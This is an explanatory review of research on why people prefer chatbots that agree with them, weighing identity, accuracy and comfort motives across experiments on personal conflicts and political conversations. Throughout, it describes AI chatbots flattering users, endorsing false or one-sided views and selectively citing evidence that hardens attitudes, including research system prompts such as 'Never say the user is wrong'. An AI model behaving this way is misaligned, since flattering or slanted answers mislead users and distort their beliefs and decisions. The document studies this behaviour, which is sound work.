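# Why users prefer chatbots that agree with them: identity motives, accuracy motives and the evidence

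## What counts as flattery from a chatbot, and how liking for it is measured

AI sycophancy, or "flattery" in everyday language, is the tendency of chatbots such as ChatGPT to agree with, praise or validate their users more than the facts or the case warrant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that the model had become sycophantic, and research on the subject has grown quickly since. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested how people react to agreeable chatbots. In most of these experiments, people like such a chatbot better than one that argues with them, but the reasons are much less settled.

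Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she kept her birthday party small and did not invite her brother, who is now hurt. She thinks he is overreacting. A flattering assistant might reply, "It was your party, and keeping it small made sense. He should respect that." A neutral assistant might reply, "Hosts often want a small gathering. Siblings often take a missing invitation personally." A challenging assistant might reply, "Would one more guest have spoiled it? He may have a point." The experiments show people replies like these and ask which they prefer.

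### The forms of sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant is insincere and hopes to gain something. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collects five dictionary definitions, most of which mention praising powerful people in the hope of some advantage. Nobody can observe such a motive in a chatbot, so researchers mostly define sycophancy by the chatbot's replies alone.

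The simplest form of sycophancy is agreement with a false claim, as when a user insists that Nice is the capital of France and the chatbot agrees. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, quotes a definition made for such cases, in which chatbots "sacrifice truthfulness for user agreement". This is easy to measure where an answer key exists. Sycophancy takes other forms in disputes without one, such as a quarrel between the host of a party and the brother she left out. The chatbot can endorse the host's action by telling her she was right to leave him out. It can accept her framing by advising her on how to handle an oversensitive brother without asking whether he is oversensitive. Or it can praise her, for instance as a thoughtful person who sets healthy boundaries.

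Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, call the affirmation of users themselves, including their actions and self-image, "social sycophancy". They show that counting agreements would miss it, because a reply can validate the user while contradicting what the user wrote. In their example, a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you".

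A chatbot can show more of one of these forms of flattery without showing more of the others, so the meaning of "more sycophantic" depends on which form is counted. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, built a mildly and a strongly flattering assistant from the same model and ran both through published tests. Both assistants validated users in 94% of replies, but the strong flatterer accepted the user's framing in 72% of replies, against 59% for the mild one. When the researchers presented the same conflict once from each party's side, the strong flatterer told both parties they were in the right in 63% of cases, against 41% for the mild one.

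Researchers do not agree on what to count, either. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered chatbots openly giving in on checkable claims, while only one covered chatbots quietly deferring to a user's supposed competence. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 chatbot behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise scored 1.74 on average. Deference shown only through tone or by avoiding criticism scored 0.21, close to neutral. Experts differed a good deal in how they rated any given behaviour. The disagreement also affects benchmark rankings, with one benchmark ranking Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested and another ranking it as the least.

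### Warmth is not agreement

A chatbot's reply can be friendly and still tell users they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues wrote such replies for one of their experiments and printed a set in their 2025 preprint. In the story, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, in the home of a sister-in-law who miscarried three weeks earlier. One reply says flatly that he is in the wrong and that his timing was inconsiderate. Another also says he was in the wrong, but it opens with "Hey there", takes a friendly tone and ends with a heart. Two more replies clear him of blame, one in a plain tone and one in a friendly tone. Because tone and verdict vary independently, the researchers can measure the effect of each.

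Many experiments do not separate agreement from tone. Naveed and Fain instructed their flattering assistants to be warm and supportive, and their accuracy-first assistant to be brief and skip unnecessary praise. Participants liked the accuracy-first assistant less, but Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether this was because of its disagreement or its tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, avoided this problem by giving all their assistants the same instructions on tone.

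People also react differently to different kinds of flattering behavior. Rehani and colleagues had 877 participants read conversations between a chatbot and someone else and rate the chatbot. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery, eagerness to please) and excitement. Participants liked excited chatbots, disliked obsequious ones and had mixed views of uncritical agreement. However, people may dislike flattery addressed to someone else but welcome the same words when addressed to them.

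### Two motives for liking agreement

The host wants to think of herself as a good sister, and a chatbot that takes her side lets her keep thinking so. This is the identity motive, the wish to keep a valued view of oneself or one's group, whether or not the belief that supports it is true. Cheng and colleagues build on this idea, reasoning that people enjoy seeing themselves as generous and honourable, so they can be expected to return to a source that confirms this view and doesn't ask them to change.

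The accuracy motive, the wish to reach the correct belief or the best decision, can also lead users to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. The host has thought about the quarrel and believes she is right, so a chatbot that agrees with her seems accurate, much as someone in warm sunshine trusts a thermometer that reads 25 degrees over one that reads 10. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) interpret their results along these lines in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In their account, users extract information from a chatbot's advice and, on average, allow for its slant. A user may also just want an easy conversation or comfort, which requires neither motive.

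The remedy depends on why users prefer agreement. If they take agreement as a sign of reliability, then showing the host that the chatbot would have sided with her brother too should make her value its agreement less. If she wants her self-image confirmed, the same demonstration may change little. The motive also matters for training, because companies train their models partly on preference data, meaning users' or raters' judgments of which reply is better. A judgment made while trying to find the right answer carries at least some information about quality, while one made out of relief at hearing "you did nothing wrong" may carry none. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 89% of the experts agreed that training on human preferences is the main cause of sycophancy, and 75% agreed that users prefer sycophantic replies.

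### How researchers build the assistants

Experimenters usually add written instructions, known as a system prompt, to a commercial model rather than train their own chatbot. Participants never see these instructions. Naveed and Fain told their most flattering chatbot "Never say the user is wrong" and required it to back down whenever the user objected. Their accuracy-first assistant had to correct errors directly and keep its position unless the user gave a genuine reason to change it. A default assistant gets no instruction about agreeing or disagreeing.

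A neutral assistant is hard to make because models tend to agree with users by default. For each neutral reply, Ibrahim and colleagues had the model answer, then used a second pass to remove any remaining validating language. For their challenging assistant, they added a hidden exchange at the start of the conversation in which a user asks the model to point out flaws and contradictions. They checked the results using benchmarks, a second model that judged a sample of the conversations, and participants' impressions. Cheng and colleagues did not use a neutral assistant, because they found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

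The chatbots used for comparison with the flattering one vary even more. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues ran, the non-flattering assistant had to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", though politely. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations about politics. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), that study's challenging chatbot questioned people's beliefs and tried to open them to other perspectives. Moral condemnation is harsher than a counterargument about gun control, so one would expect almost any alternative to seem pleasant by comparison.

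### What participants report afterwards

After the conversation, participants usually fill in rating scales. Naveed and Fain asked participants to rate, on a five-point scale, their agreement with statements such as "Overall, I am satisfied with this conversation". Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate the quality of the reply and, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use the model again for similar questions. They also measured performance trust (whether the model seems dependable and capable) separately from moral trust (whether it seems truthful and has integrity). Rathje and colleagues measured participants' enjoyment and how biased they thought the chatbot was.

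People can say they would use a chatbot again without having to act on it, so a few studies use stronger measures. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled assistants in random order, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. This let each person compare the assistants directly, which someone who rates only one cannot do. Conlon and Schwardmann measured perceived usefulness and enjoyment after each of a series of decisions. They also asked an incentivised question about using the same chatbot for a future decision, meaning that the answer can have consequences for the person who gives it, which discourages polite or careless answers.

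Most of these experiments randomly assign each participant to an assistant. If participants chose their own, those who picked the flattering assistant might be fonder of chatbots in general, so their high ratings would not be evidence about the effect of flattery. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly across the groups. With enough participants, a clear gap between the group averages can then be attributed to the assistant.

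To compare gaps across studies that use different scales, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (roughly, how far individuals typically lie from the average). In a three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Users of the flattering assistant averaged 5.51 on a 7-point scale and users of the neutral one averaged 5.70. Dividing the 0.19-point gap by the standard deviation of about 0.95 gives d = 0.20. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly picked member of the higher group outscores a randomly picked member of the lower group about 56% of the time when d is 0.2 and about 64% when d is 0.5, compared with 50% when there is no difference.

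Cheng and colleagues report that people who had chatted with the flattering model were 13% more likely to return to it. The 13% refers to a rise of 0.61 points in the average rating on a 7-point scale, not to an increase in the number of people who came back.

### Three different claims

"People prefer flattering chatbots" can mean that they prefer a flattering chatbot to a challenging one, a flattering chatbot to a neutral one, or a more flattering chatbot to the default. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If average enjoyment ratings were 4.0 for a challenging assistant and 5.5 for both a neutral and a flattering one, people would prefer the flattering assistant to the challenging one, but the ratings would show a dislike of contradiction rather than a liking for flattery. Testing whether active agreement adds anything requires a comparison with a neutral assistant,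 which is why Ibrahim and colleagues built their studies around that comparison.

Comparing a more flattering chatbot with a default assistant tests whether a company would please its users by making its present chatbot more flattering. Default assistants already agree with users often, so finding no gain does not show that users are indifferent to agreement. They may already be getting as much as they want. Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that extra flattery slightly lowered participants' ratings, draw the same distinction.

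| Study | What the flattering assistant was compared with |
|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An assistant that judged the user to be in the wrong |
| Rathje and colleagues | A challenging assistant, a default assistant (in two of three experiments) and a chat about pets |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral assistant, and in two of five studies a challenging one as well |
| Naveed and Fain | An accuracy-first assistant and a default assistant |
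| Conlon and Schwardmann | A default assistant and no chat at all |

The default assistant also varies between experiments. Rathje and colleagues used GPT-4o in one experiment and GPT-5 in the next, and Naveed and Fain used GPT-5.4-mini, so "more flattering than default" has a different baseline each time. Conlon and Schwardmann checked their baseline by sending the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found that their own default assistant was about as sycophantic as the average model.

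## Two motives that could explain the preference, and how to tell them apart

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) describes a dispute among psychologists about why people believe flattering things about themselves. Early researchers assumed that people do so because they want to. In the 1970s, critics replied that all the experiments cited as proof could be explained without that motive. For example, a student with years of good marks who fails an intelligence test has sound reasons to doubt the test, even if she doesn't care about being clever. Similarly, a user who rates an agreeable chatbot highly may be protecting her self-image, or she may be judging the chatbot by the best evidence she has, which is her own opinion.

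### The identity account

Kunda ran an experiment to rule out prior beliefs as the explanation. Participants read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about caffeine but were not at risk according to the article, consumption made no difference. Even among women, the gap appeared only when the article described the risks as serious. Prior beliefs cannot easily explain why consumption mattered only when the claimed risk was serious and applied to the reader.

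In Kunda's account, people search their memory for reasons that support the conclusion they want, and they adopt it only if they find a case that would persuade an outsider. In a later study by Sherman and Kunda, readers with a motive to reject some research on caffeine could still tell its stronger methods from its weaker ones, but they rated all of the methods lower than other readers did. If this account is right, a chatbot that gives a user three good reasons for her view should please her more than one that only says "you're right", because she doesn't have to find the reasons herself.

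People may also protect their group's beliefs. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence according to what one's group believes. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, Kahan (2016) argues that this can be rational for the individual. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong does her no harm, but disagreeing with her friends and colleagues may harm her a lot.

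If people reason this way, intelligence won't necessarily help. Kahan describes an experiment in which participants interpreted data on gun control. Those who were good with numbers did better than the rest when the correct reading favoured their side, but were even more inclined to reject it when it didn't. In *Sorting Fact from Fiction* (2026), higher cognitive ability helped people judge news correctly, even when the correct answer went against their own positions, but on some topics it made the bias worse.

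*The Partisan Brain* (Van Bavel and Pereira, 2018) combines the two motives in one model. People value a belief partly for its accuracy and partly for other benefits, such as belonging, status or a sense of being moral, and they distort the belief when those benefits outweigh accuracy. The paper cites studies in which people judged a welfare policy by how generous it was until they learned which party backed it, and then mostly followed their party. This could reflect loyalty, but the paper notes that people may also be using the party's position as a shortcut to the right answer, so following one's party is not in itself evidence of an identity motive.

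### What people choose to read

Before chatbots, most experiments on the preference for agreement tested what people chose to read. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled 91 studies with just under 8,000 participants. In a typical study, people stated an opinion or made a decision, then chose what to read from a list of article titles, half supporting their position and half opposing it. On average they preferred the supporting articles (d = 0.36), and the odds of choosing one were about 1.9 times the odds of choosing an opposing article.

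Two results fit the identity account. The preference was stronger on topics tied to people's lasting values, such as abortion (0.51), than on other topics (0.24). In studies that compared levels of commitment, it was also stronger among people highly committed to their position (0.43) than among the weakly committed (0.15).

The preference reversed, to −0.39, when the opposing material was more useful for the task. People preparing for a debate, for example, wanted to know the other side's arguments. In a University of Illinois News Bureau release, Albarracín compared this to buyers who love a house but still have it inspected. The −0.39 figure comes from only 11 of the 300 groups in the analysis, so it is less certain than the average.

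Contrary to the theory, people were no more even-handed when the issue could affect their own lives (0.39, against 0.35 for issues that could not). Hart and colleagues had expected them to be, because a mistake would then harm them.

Participants in these studies also chose what to read from titles or summaries, whereas users in chatbot experiments rate a reply after reading it. Hart and colleagues left out studies of how much people liked material they had already seen. People might avoid opposing articles and still respect a good counterargument once they have read it.

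### Praise from a machine

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them neutral feedback, praise they believed was sincere, or praise they knew was unrelated to their performance. Those who received the unrelated praise felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who received neutral feedback. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise was sincere.

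This is hard to explain by any accuracy motive, since the participants knew the praise carried no information. But with about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between sincere and empty praise. It also cannot show whether the praise improved people's view of themselves or just their mood.

Nass and others took such results as evidence that people treat computers much as they treat other people. Shechtman and Horowitz challenge this in *Media Inequality in Conversation*. Their participants all held a structured conversation by text with a computer program, but those who believed a person was replying put more effort into the relationship than those who knew it was a program. The effects of flattery found between people may therefore be weaker when the flattery comes from a chatbot.

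According to the psychologist William Swann's self-verification theory, people look for feedback that confirms what they already think of themselves, even when it is unflattering. In experiments by Swann and colleagues, people with a low opinion of themselves tended to prefer to spend time with someone who had rated them poorly rather than someone who had rated them well. A user who writes "I'm hopeless with money" might therefore trust a chatbot more if it agrees than if it assures her she is doing fine.

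Swann's result could be explained by a wish to keep a stable picture of oneself, good or bad, but not by an identity motive defined as a wish to keep a *valued* one. The accuracy motive could also explain it, because someone who is sure she is bad with money has reason to doubt anyone who tells her otherwise.

### The accuracy account

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, make this reasoning precise with an economic model of news outlets. Consumers in the model are unsure which outlets are good, and they infer that an outlet is better when its reports match what they already expected. They do this even though they have no desire to be told they are right.

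Suppose a user is 80% sure that a new speed limit has reduced accidents in her town, and she asks a source she knows nothing about. Half of all sources give the right answer 90% of the time. The other half are right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

If she asked 100 good sources a different question each, and was 80% sure of her own answer every time, she would be right on 80 questions, and the sources would agree with her on 72 of those. They would also mistakenly agree with her on 2 of the 20 she got wrong, making 74 agreements in total. A hundred coin-tossing sources would agree with her 50 times. Agreement therefore raises the chance that her source is a good one from 50% to about 60% (74 of the 124 sources that agree), and disagreement lowers it to about 34% (26 of the 76 that disagree).

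In general, if the user's confidence is p, a good source agrees with her with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), which simplifies to 0.1 + 0.8p. A coin-tossing source agrees with probability 0.5 whatever she thinks. Since the two kinds are equally common, the chance that an agreeing source is good is (0.1 + 0.8p) / (0.6 + 0.8p). The gap between agreeing and disagreeing sources depends heavily on how sure she is:

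| User's confidence | Chance the source is good if it agrees | Chance the source is good if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 55% | 43% |
| 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 95% | 63% | 22% |

A user who is 50% sure has no opinion to test the source against, so agreement and disagreement tell her nothing about its quality.

A user can trust an assistant less for disagreeing with her and still learn from it. The user who was 80% sure that the speed limit works should be about 63% sure if the assistant disagrees and about 90% sure if it agrees.

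All this assumes that the chatbot answers without regard to her opinion. Suppose she learns that it agrees with everyone. A well-informed chatbot and an ignorant one would then both agree with her every time, so its agreement is no evidence that it is well-informed. Its agreement is also no evidence about the speed limit, so her confidence should stay at 80%.

Suppose instead she knows that the chatbot sides with the user in half its replies regardless of the facts and answers honestly in the rest. Agreement now raises the chance that it is well informed to only 54%. Disagreement still lowers it to 34%, because the chatbot disagrees only when it is answering honestly. So even a user who fully accounts for flattery, like those in Conlon and Schwardmann's theoretical model, would have some reason to trust a chatbot less after it contradicted her.

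Gentzkow and Shapiro use the same logic to explain slanted news. Outlets slant their reporting towards their customers' beliefs to look reliable, which can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets. Their model predicts less slant where customers get independent evidence of the truth. By the same reasoning, agreeing with users should improve a chatbot's reputation less on questions where they soon find out the answer, such as whether a piece of code runs, than on questions such as whether a brother was oversensitive.

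### Ease, comfort and manners

A user may also like an agreeable chatbot because agreement takes less effort, a reason that involves neither her identity nor the truth. Hart and colleagues suggest that people may find supporting information easier to process, and therefore more attractive, though they had no data to test this. Kunda cites older work on decision-making in which people weigh accuracy against the effort it takes. Someone asking a chatbot for dinner ideas may not want to defend her choice of pasta, even if the choice has nothing to do with her identity and she has no view about how reliable the chatbot is.

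Users may also prefer agreement because they want emotional support. After a quarrel, a user may want to hear "that sounds painful", which offers sympathy without taking her side. If that reply pleases her as much as "you did nothing wrong", she was probably looking for comfort, which a kind but neutral assistant could provide.

She may also simply dislike rudeness, which many experiments do not separate from disagreement.

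However, comfort cannot explain everything people seek out. In *Miserable But Validated*, a thesis on why people seek information they agree with, Hillman (2024) points out that divisive political content is often deliberately inflammatory. Existing theories predict that people in a neutral or good mood should find it unpleasant. Hillman tries to explain its appeal through validation and belonging. If people read angry articles because the articles express anger they already feel, then part of the appeal of agreement is unrelated to feeling good.

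### Telling the explanations apart

Many findings that look like motivated reasoning fit more than one of these accounts. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes an experiment in which participants saw the profile of an MIT professor with a Harvard doctorate. Some read that he considered global warming a high risk, and others that he considered it a low one. Participants were more likely to call him an expert when his position matched the one common in their political group. The accuracy account also predicts this. A participant who is 95% sure that warming is a serious risk has some reason to doubt a professor who denies it, just as the user in the example doubts a source that contradicts her about the speed limit.

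One way round this is to keep people's confidence fixed and vary how much the topic matters to their identity. Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, did something close to this. Participants gave estimates that they considered equally likely to be too high or too low. A source then told them that the true figure was higher or lower than their estimate, and they judged whether the source was truthful. They were in the position of the user who is 50% sure, so neither message should have affected their trust. But they put more trust in messages that suited their politics, on subjects including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is strong evidence that an identity motive exists, at least in politics, but it does not show how much of the preference for chatbots that agree with users the motive explains.

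Hart and colleagues offer weaker evidence of the same kind. The effect of values remained when they adjusted for confidence and the other factors. But the adjustment was crude, because they had to code confidence as "moderate" for 224 of the 300 groups, mostly for lack of information.

Under the accuracy account, surer users should prefer agreement more, as in the speed-limit example. Hart and colleagues instead found a weaker preference among confident people (0.23) than among unconfident ones (0.45), which they attribute to unconfident people's greater need for protection. However, their measure of confidence mixed several things, including anxiety, mood and false feedback about people's abilities. Two studies that asked people how confident they were in the attitude itself found the opposite, with effects of about 1.7 to 1.8 for confident people and about 1.0 for the rest, so the question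 remains open.

Researchers can also tell users about the slant. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) changed American voters' beliefs about whether an outlet was biased to the left, to the right or not at all, then measured their demand for a newsletter of its articles. Both left-wing and right-wing voters lost much of their interest in an outlet they believed was biased toward the other side, but not in one they believed was biased toward their own. People who cared only about accuracy would have been wary of both biases. In a 2023 version of the paper, Chopra and colleagues estimated that the wishes for accuracy and for confirmation were about equally important.

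For chatbots, the equivalent is to show users the hidden instructions. If they still prefer the flattering assistant once they know it agrees with everyone, the accuracy motive cannot explain the remaining preference. If the preference disappears, either motive could explain the result. Disclosure could also spoil the flattery for someone who only wanted her self-image confirmed, because in Kunda's account people need a respectable reason to believe what they want to believe, and praise from a chatbot told to give it is a poor reason.

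Paying people for right answers raises a similar difficulty. Kahan discusses a study by Bullock and colleagues in which payment narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions. Bullock and colleagues concluded that the gap partly reflected people cheering for their side rather than saying what they believed. Kahan objects that nobody pays voters for correct beliefs in ordinary life. The money may have given participants a motive they normally lack, and if so, the unpaid answers better reflect how they ordinarily think.

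Payment does not remove all partisanship. Jakesch, Koren and colleagues, in *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, offered financial incentives to 400 Americans and found that their trust in news claims still depended largely on whether the claims suited their politics. Some of the partisan answers, especially from right-leaning participants, expressed support for their side rather than sincere belief.

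With a chatbot, Kahan's objection applies mainly to conversations where nothing practical is at stake. A user choosing between two mortgages could already lose money if the answer is wrong, so a paid experiment resembles her situation quite closely. It is much less like asking a chatbot whether one's politics are sound.

Another test is to separate facts from validation, as Rathje and colleagues did with political chatbots. One assistant might give one-sided evidence in a flat tone, and another might praise the user's view without giving evidence. Someone who wants only the truth should gain nothing from the praise. Researchers would also need a sympathetic assistant that does not take the user's side, to separate the identity motive from a wish for comfort.

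| What researchers do | Identity account | Accuracy account | Ease, comfort and manners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for right answers | The preference shrinks if the money outweighs the wish for confirmation | The preference remains, because users already wanted the right answer | The preference shrinks if users think ease or comfort will cost them money |
| Reveal that the chatbot agrees with everyone | Some preference may remain, but less if users need a credible reason to believe the praise | The extra trust disappears | The preference remains |
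| Hold confidence fixed and make the topic more important to identity | The preference grows | The preference stays the same | The preference stays the same, unless the topic is also more upsetting |
| Separate facts from validation | Users like validation even without facts, and also like one-sided facts that support them | Supporting facts raise trust, and validation alone adds nothing | Users like a warm or undemanding reply even if it does not take their side |

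## Experiments on political conversations

Many people treat their political opinions as part of who they are, so an identity motive should be easier to find in conversations about politics than in those about everyday topics such as food. Political conversations with chatbots are also common. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall estimates from a survey that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT about politics.

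The main experiments on flattery in politics are three by Rathje and colleagues, with a total of 3,285 participants. People preferred chatbots that took their side to chatbots that argued with them. But in other studies, people of all parties rated neutral answers above slanted ones, and many readers chose to remove opinion from their news. Whether these findings conflict depends on what each study compared.

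### Flattering and challenging chatbots

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and how certain they were of their view. They then had a short discussion with one of four versions of GPT-4o. The flattering version affirmed the participant's view, the challenging version questioned it, and the default version had no special instructions. The fourth version, used as a control, talked about owning dogs and cats. Participants then rated gun control again, as Hedrih describes.

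The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, GPT-5 and three new topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. In each experiment, the researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans fairly similar. Otherwise, a chatbot that agreed with users would mostly have defended one party's positions.

The third experiment also separated facts from validation. Some flattering chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's view, while others affirmed the view without giving any facts. The researchers divided the challenging chatbots in the same way. These invented replies to a supporter of background checks for gun buyers show the four combinations:

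| | With facts | Without facts |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "You're right. Several studies link background checks with fewer gun deaths." | "You're right, and you clearly care about people's safety." |
| Challenging | "Other studies found no fall in gun deaths after states introduced checks." | "Are you sure? Plenty of thoughtful people see this differently." |

In all three experiments, participants preferred the flattering chatbots to the challenging ones and also chose to interact with the flattering ones. The experiments had no neutral assistant for comparison, so the preference could be mostly a dislike of being contradicted. Naveed and Fain's study, which included policy discussions among its tasks, has the same limitation.

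### How far attitudes moved

According to the preprint figures Iyer quotes, the flattering chatbot raised attitude extremity (how far a person's attitude is from the midpoint of the scale) by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. These changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 100, a gun-control supporter who started at 70 would end up at about 73 after talking to the flattering chatbot. However, the conversations were short, and people who talk to a chatbot every week might move further.

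Without the control group, who talked about pets, the researchers could not have known whether flattery hardened people's views or argument softened them. People who talked to the challenging chatbot ended up more moderate than the control group, so argument must have softened views to some extent.

The results that Iyer quotes from the third experiment are harder to interpret because they compare flattering chatbots directly with challenging ones. Participants had more extreme attitudes after flattery with facts than after a challenge with facts, but some or all of that gap could be due to the challenging chatbot making people more moderate.

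Rathje and colleagues had expected the default GPT-4o to make attitudes more extreme as well, since default chatbots tend to agree with users, but they found no significant increase. With about 270 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small increase, but the default chatbot may also plausibly have no such effect. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the data editor of the Financial Times that chatbots tend to move users towards mainstream opinion and expert judgment. A chatbot can be pleasant to a user and still mention the evidence on both sides.

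Participants who talked to flattering chatbots about public policy also became more likely to consider themselves better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. It seems that being told they are right about an issue such as immigration can make people think better of themselves in general.

The identity account assumes such a link between agreement and self-image. However, an effect of flattery need not be the reason people like it. Wine makes people sleepy, but most people don't drink it for that reason. The case for the identity motive would be stronger if the participants whose self-ratings rose most also enjoyed the conversation most.

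### Facts changed attitudes and validation made the conversation enjoyable

In the third experiment, the flattering and challenging chatbots affected attitudes differently only when they gave facts. Iyer reports that when they gave none, the extremity of users' attitudes did not differ between them. Rathje and colleagues conclude that users enjoyed the flattering chatbots more because of the validation, not the facts.

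This counts against the accuracy motive as an explanation of enjoyment. If that motive explained enjoyment, people would be happier with a study they can use, even a one-sided one, than with praise.

The result also fits poorly with Kunda's version of the identity account, which likewise predicts that people enjoy supporting reasons more than bare agreement. People who already hold a view on abortion or guns may have plenty of reasons for it and not need a chatbot to find more. Or people may enjoy validation simply because it is friendly, which has little to do with identity, just as a chatbot that questions everything the user says and offers no evidence is tiresome on any subject.

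Enjoyment is only one part of a preference. A voter might more enjoy talking to a chatbot that cheers on their views, yet still consult one that gives facts before a referendum. The experiment's enjoyment results are therefore evidence for the identity motive or a wish for comfort, but they don't show that accuracy is unimportant when people choose a chatbot to rely on.

Attitudes, by contrast, can change even when users aren't protecting an identity or seeking comfort. Suppose a user is 70% sure that a gun law saves lives, and six equally good studies have tested it, three with favourable results and three with unfavourable ones. Each favourable result is twice as likely if the law works as if it doesn't, and each unfavourable result is half as likely. If she hears about all six studies, she should remain 70% sure, because the results cancel out. If the chatbot mentions only the three favourable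 studies and she takes them for a fair sample of the research, her odds rise from 7:3 to 56:3, so she should become about 95% sure. If it mentions only the three unfavourable ones, her confidence should fall to about 23%.

This calculation does not depend on what she would like to be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues more generally that a chatbot that selects evidence to suit the user's view can raise the confidence of even a perfectly rational user. The changes Rathje and colleagues measured were much smaller than those in the example. This is unsurprising, because people's views on gun control rest on values and years of argument as well as on studies.

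The user's only mistake in the example is to assume that a one-sided selection is fair. Participants in the experiments seem to have made the same mistake, but mainly when the selection supported their views.

### Why agreement seems unbiased

Participants viewed the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the challenging chatbots as highly biased, even though both kinds had one-sided instructions.

Accuracy and identity motives could each produce this result. A user who wants accurate information and is confident in her view has reason to doubt a source that contradicts it. If she believes that nine studies in ten support background checks, a chatbot that leaves out the tenth hardly misleads her, while one that dwells on it seems biased. But she may also be protecting her side by looking hard for faults in opposing arguments and accepting arguments she likes with little scrutiny.

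Thaler's method could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would ask factual political questions to which participants think both answers are equally likely, then test whether participants suspect the chatbot of bias more often when its answer reflects badly on their own party.

Another, simpler explanation is that disagreement is easier to notice. People who hear an objection to everything they say soon realise that the chatbot has a purpose, whereas a chatbot that agrees appears to be simply following the conversation. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes related research by Sun and Wang, whose participants often thought an AI was more authentic when it subtly shifted its stance towards theirs. According to Sun, people can often recognise excessive flattery, but a shift of opinion in a neutral tone is much harder to detect.

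Contradiction does not always make a chatbot look biased, though. As Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) points out, participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts found flattering and non-flattering replies equally "neutral", even though the non-flattering replies judged the user to be in the wrong. Perhaps users can put a chatbot's disagreement about immigration down to political bias, but have no equally obvious explanation when it tells them to apologise to a brother.

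A chatbot can be less persuasive when users suspect it of political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans, each of whom disagreed with the consensus among economists on an economic policy question. ChatGPT was instructed to remain truthful and tried to persuade them over three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources from the opposing party. Some of these participants also saw a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party. A control group saw no warning.

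The randomly assigned warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive. A chatbot that challenges users may therefore have less influence than the quality of its arguments justifies, because users already suspect it of bias. But it is sensible to discount a source you believe is biased, so this result doesn't show that the participants were protecting their identity.

### Do people prefer neutral answers?

If people wanted their politics confirmed above all, they should prefer answers slanted towards their own side to neutral ones. Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer collected evidence on this in a study of how Americans see the politics of AI models. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Participants compared anonymous answers in pairs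 and judged which way each one leaned, which produced 180,126 judgments (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and participants thought this answer leaned left. They thought a Google model's answer was neutral. It gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

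Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than slanted ones. Republicans rated answers with a Republican slant higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats were similarly generous to answers with a Democratic slant. But members of both parties still rated neutral answers higher than those slanted toward their own side. Hall concludes that Americans on the whole don't want "sycophantic" AI that echoes their politics.

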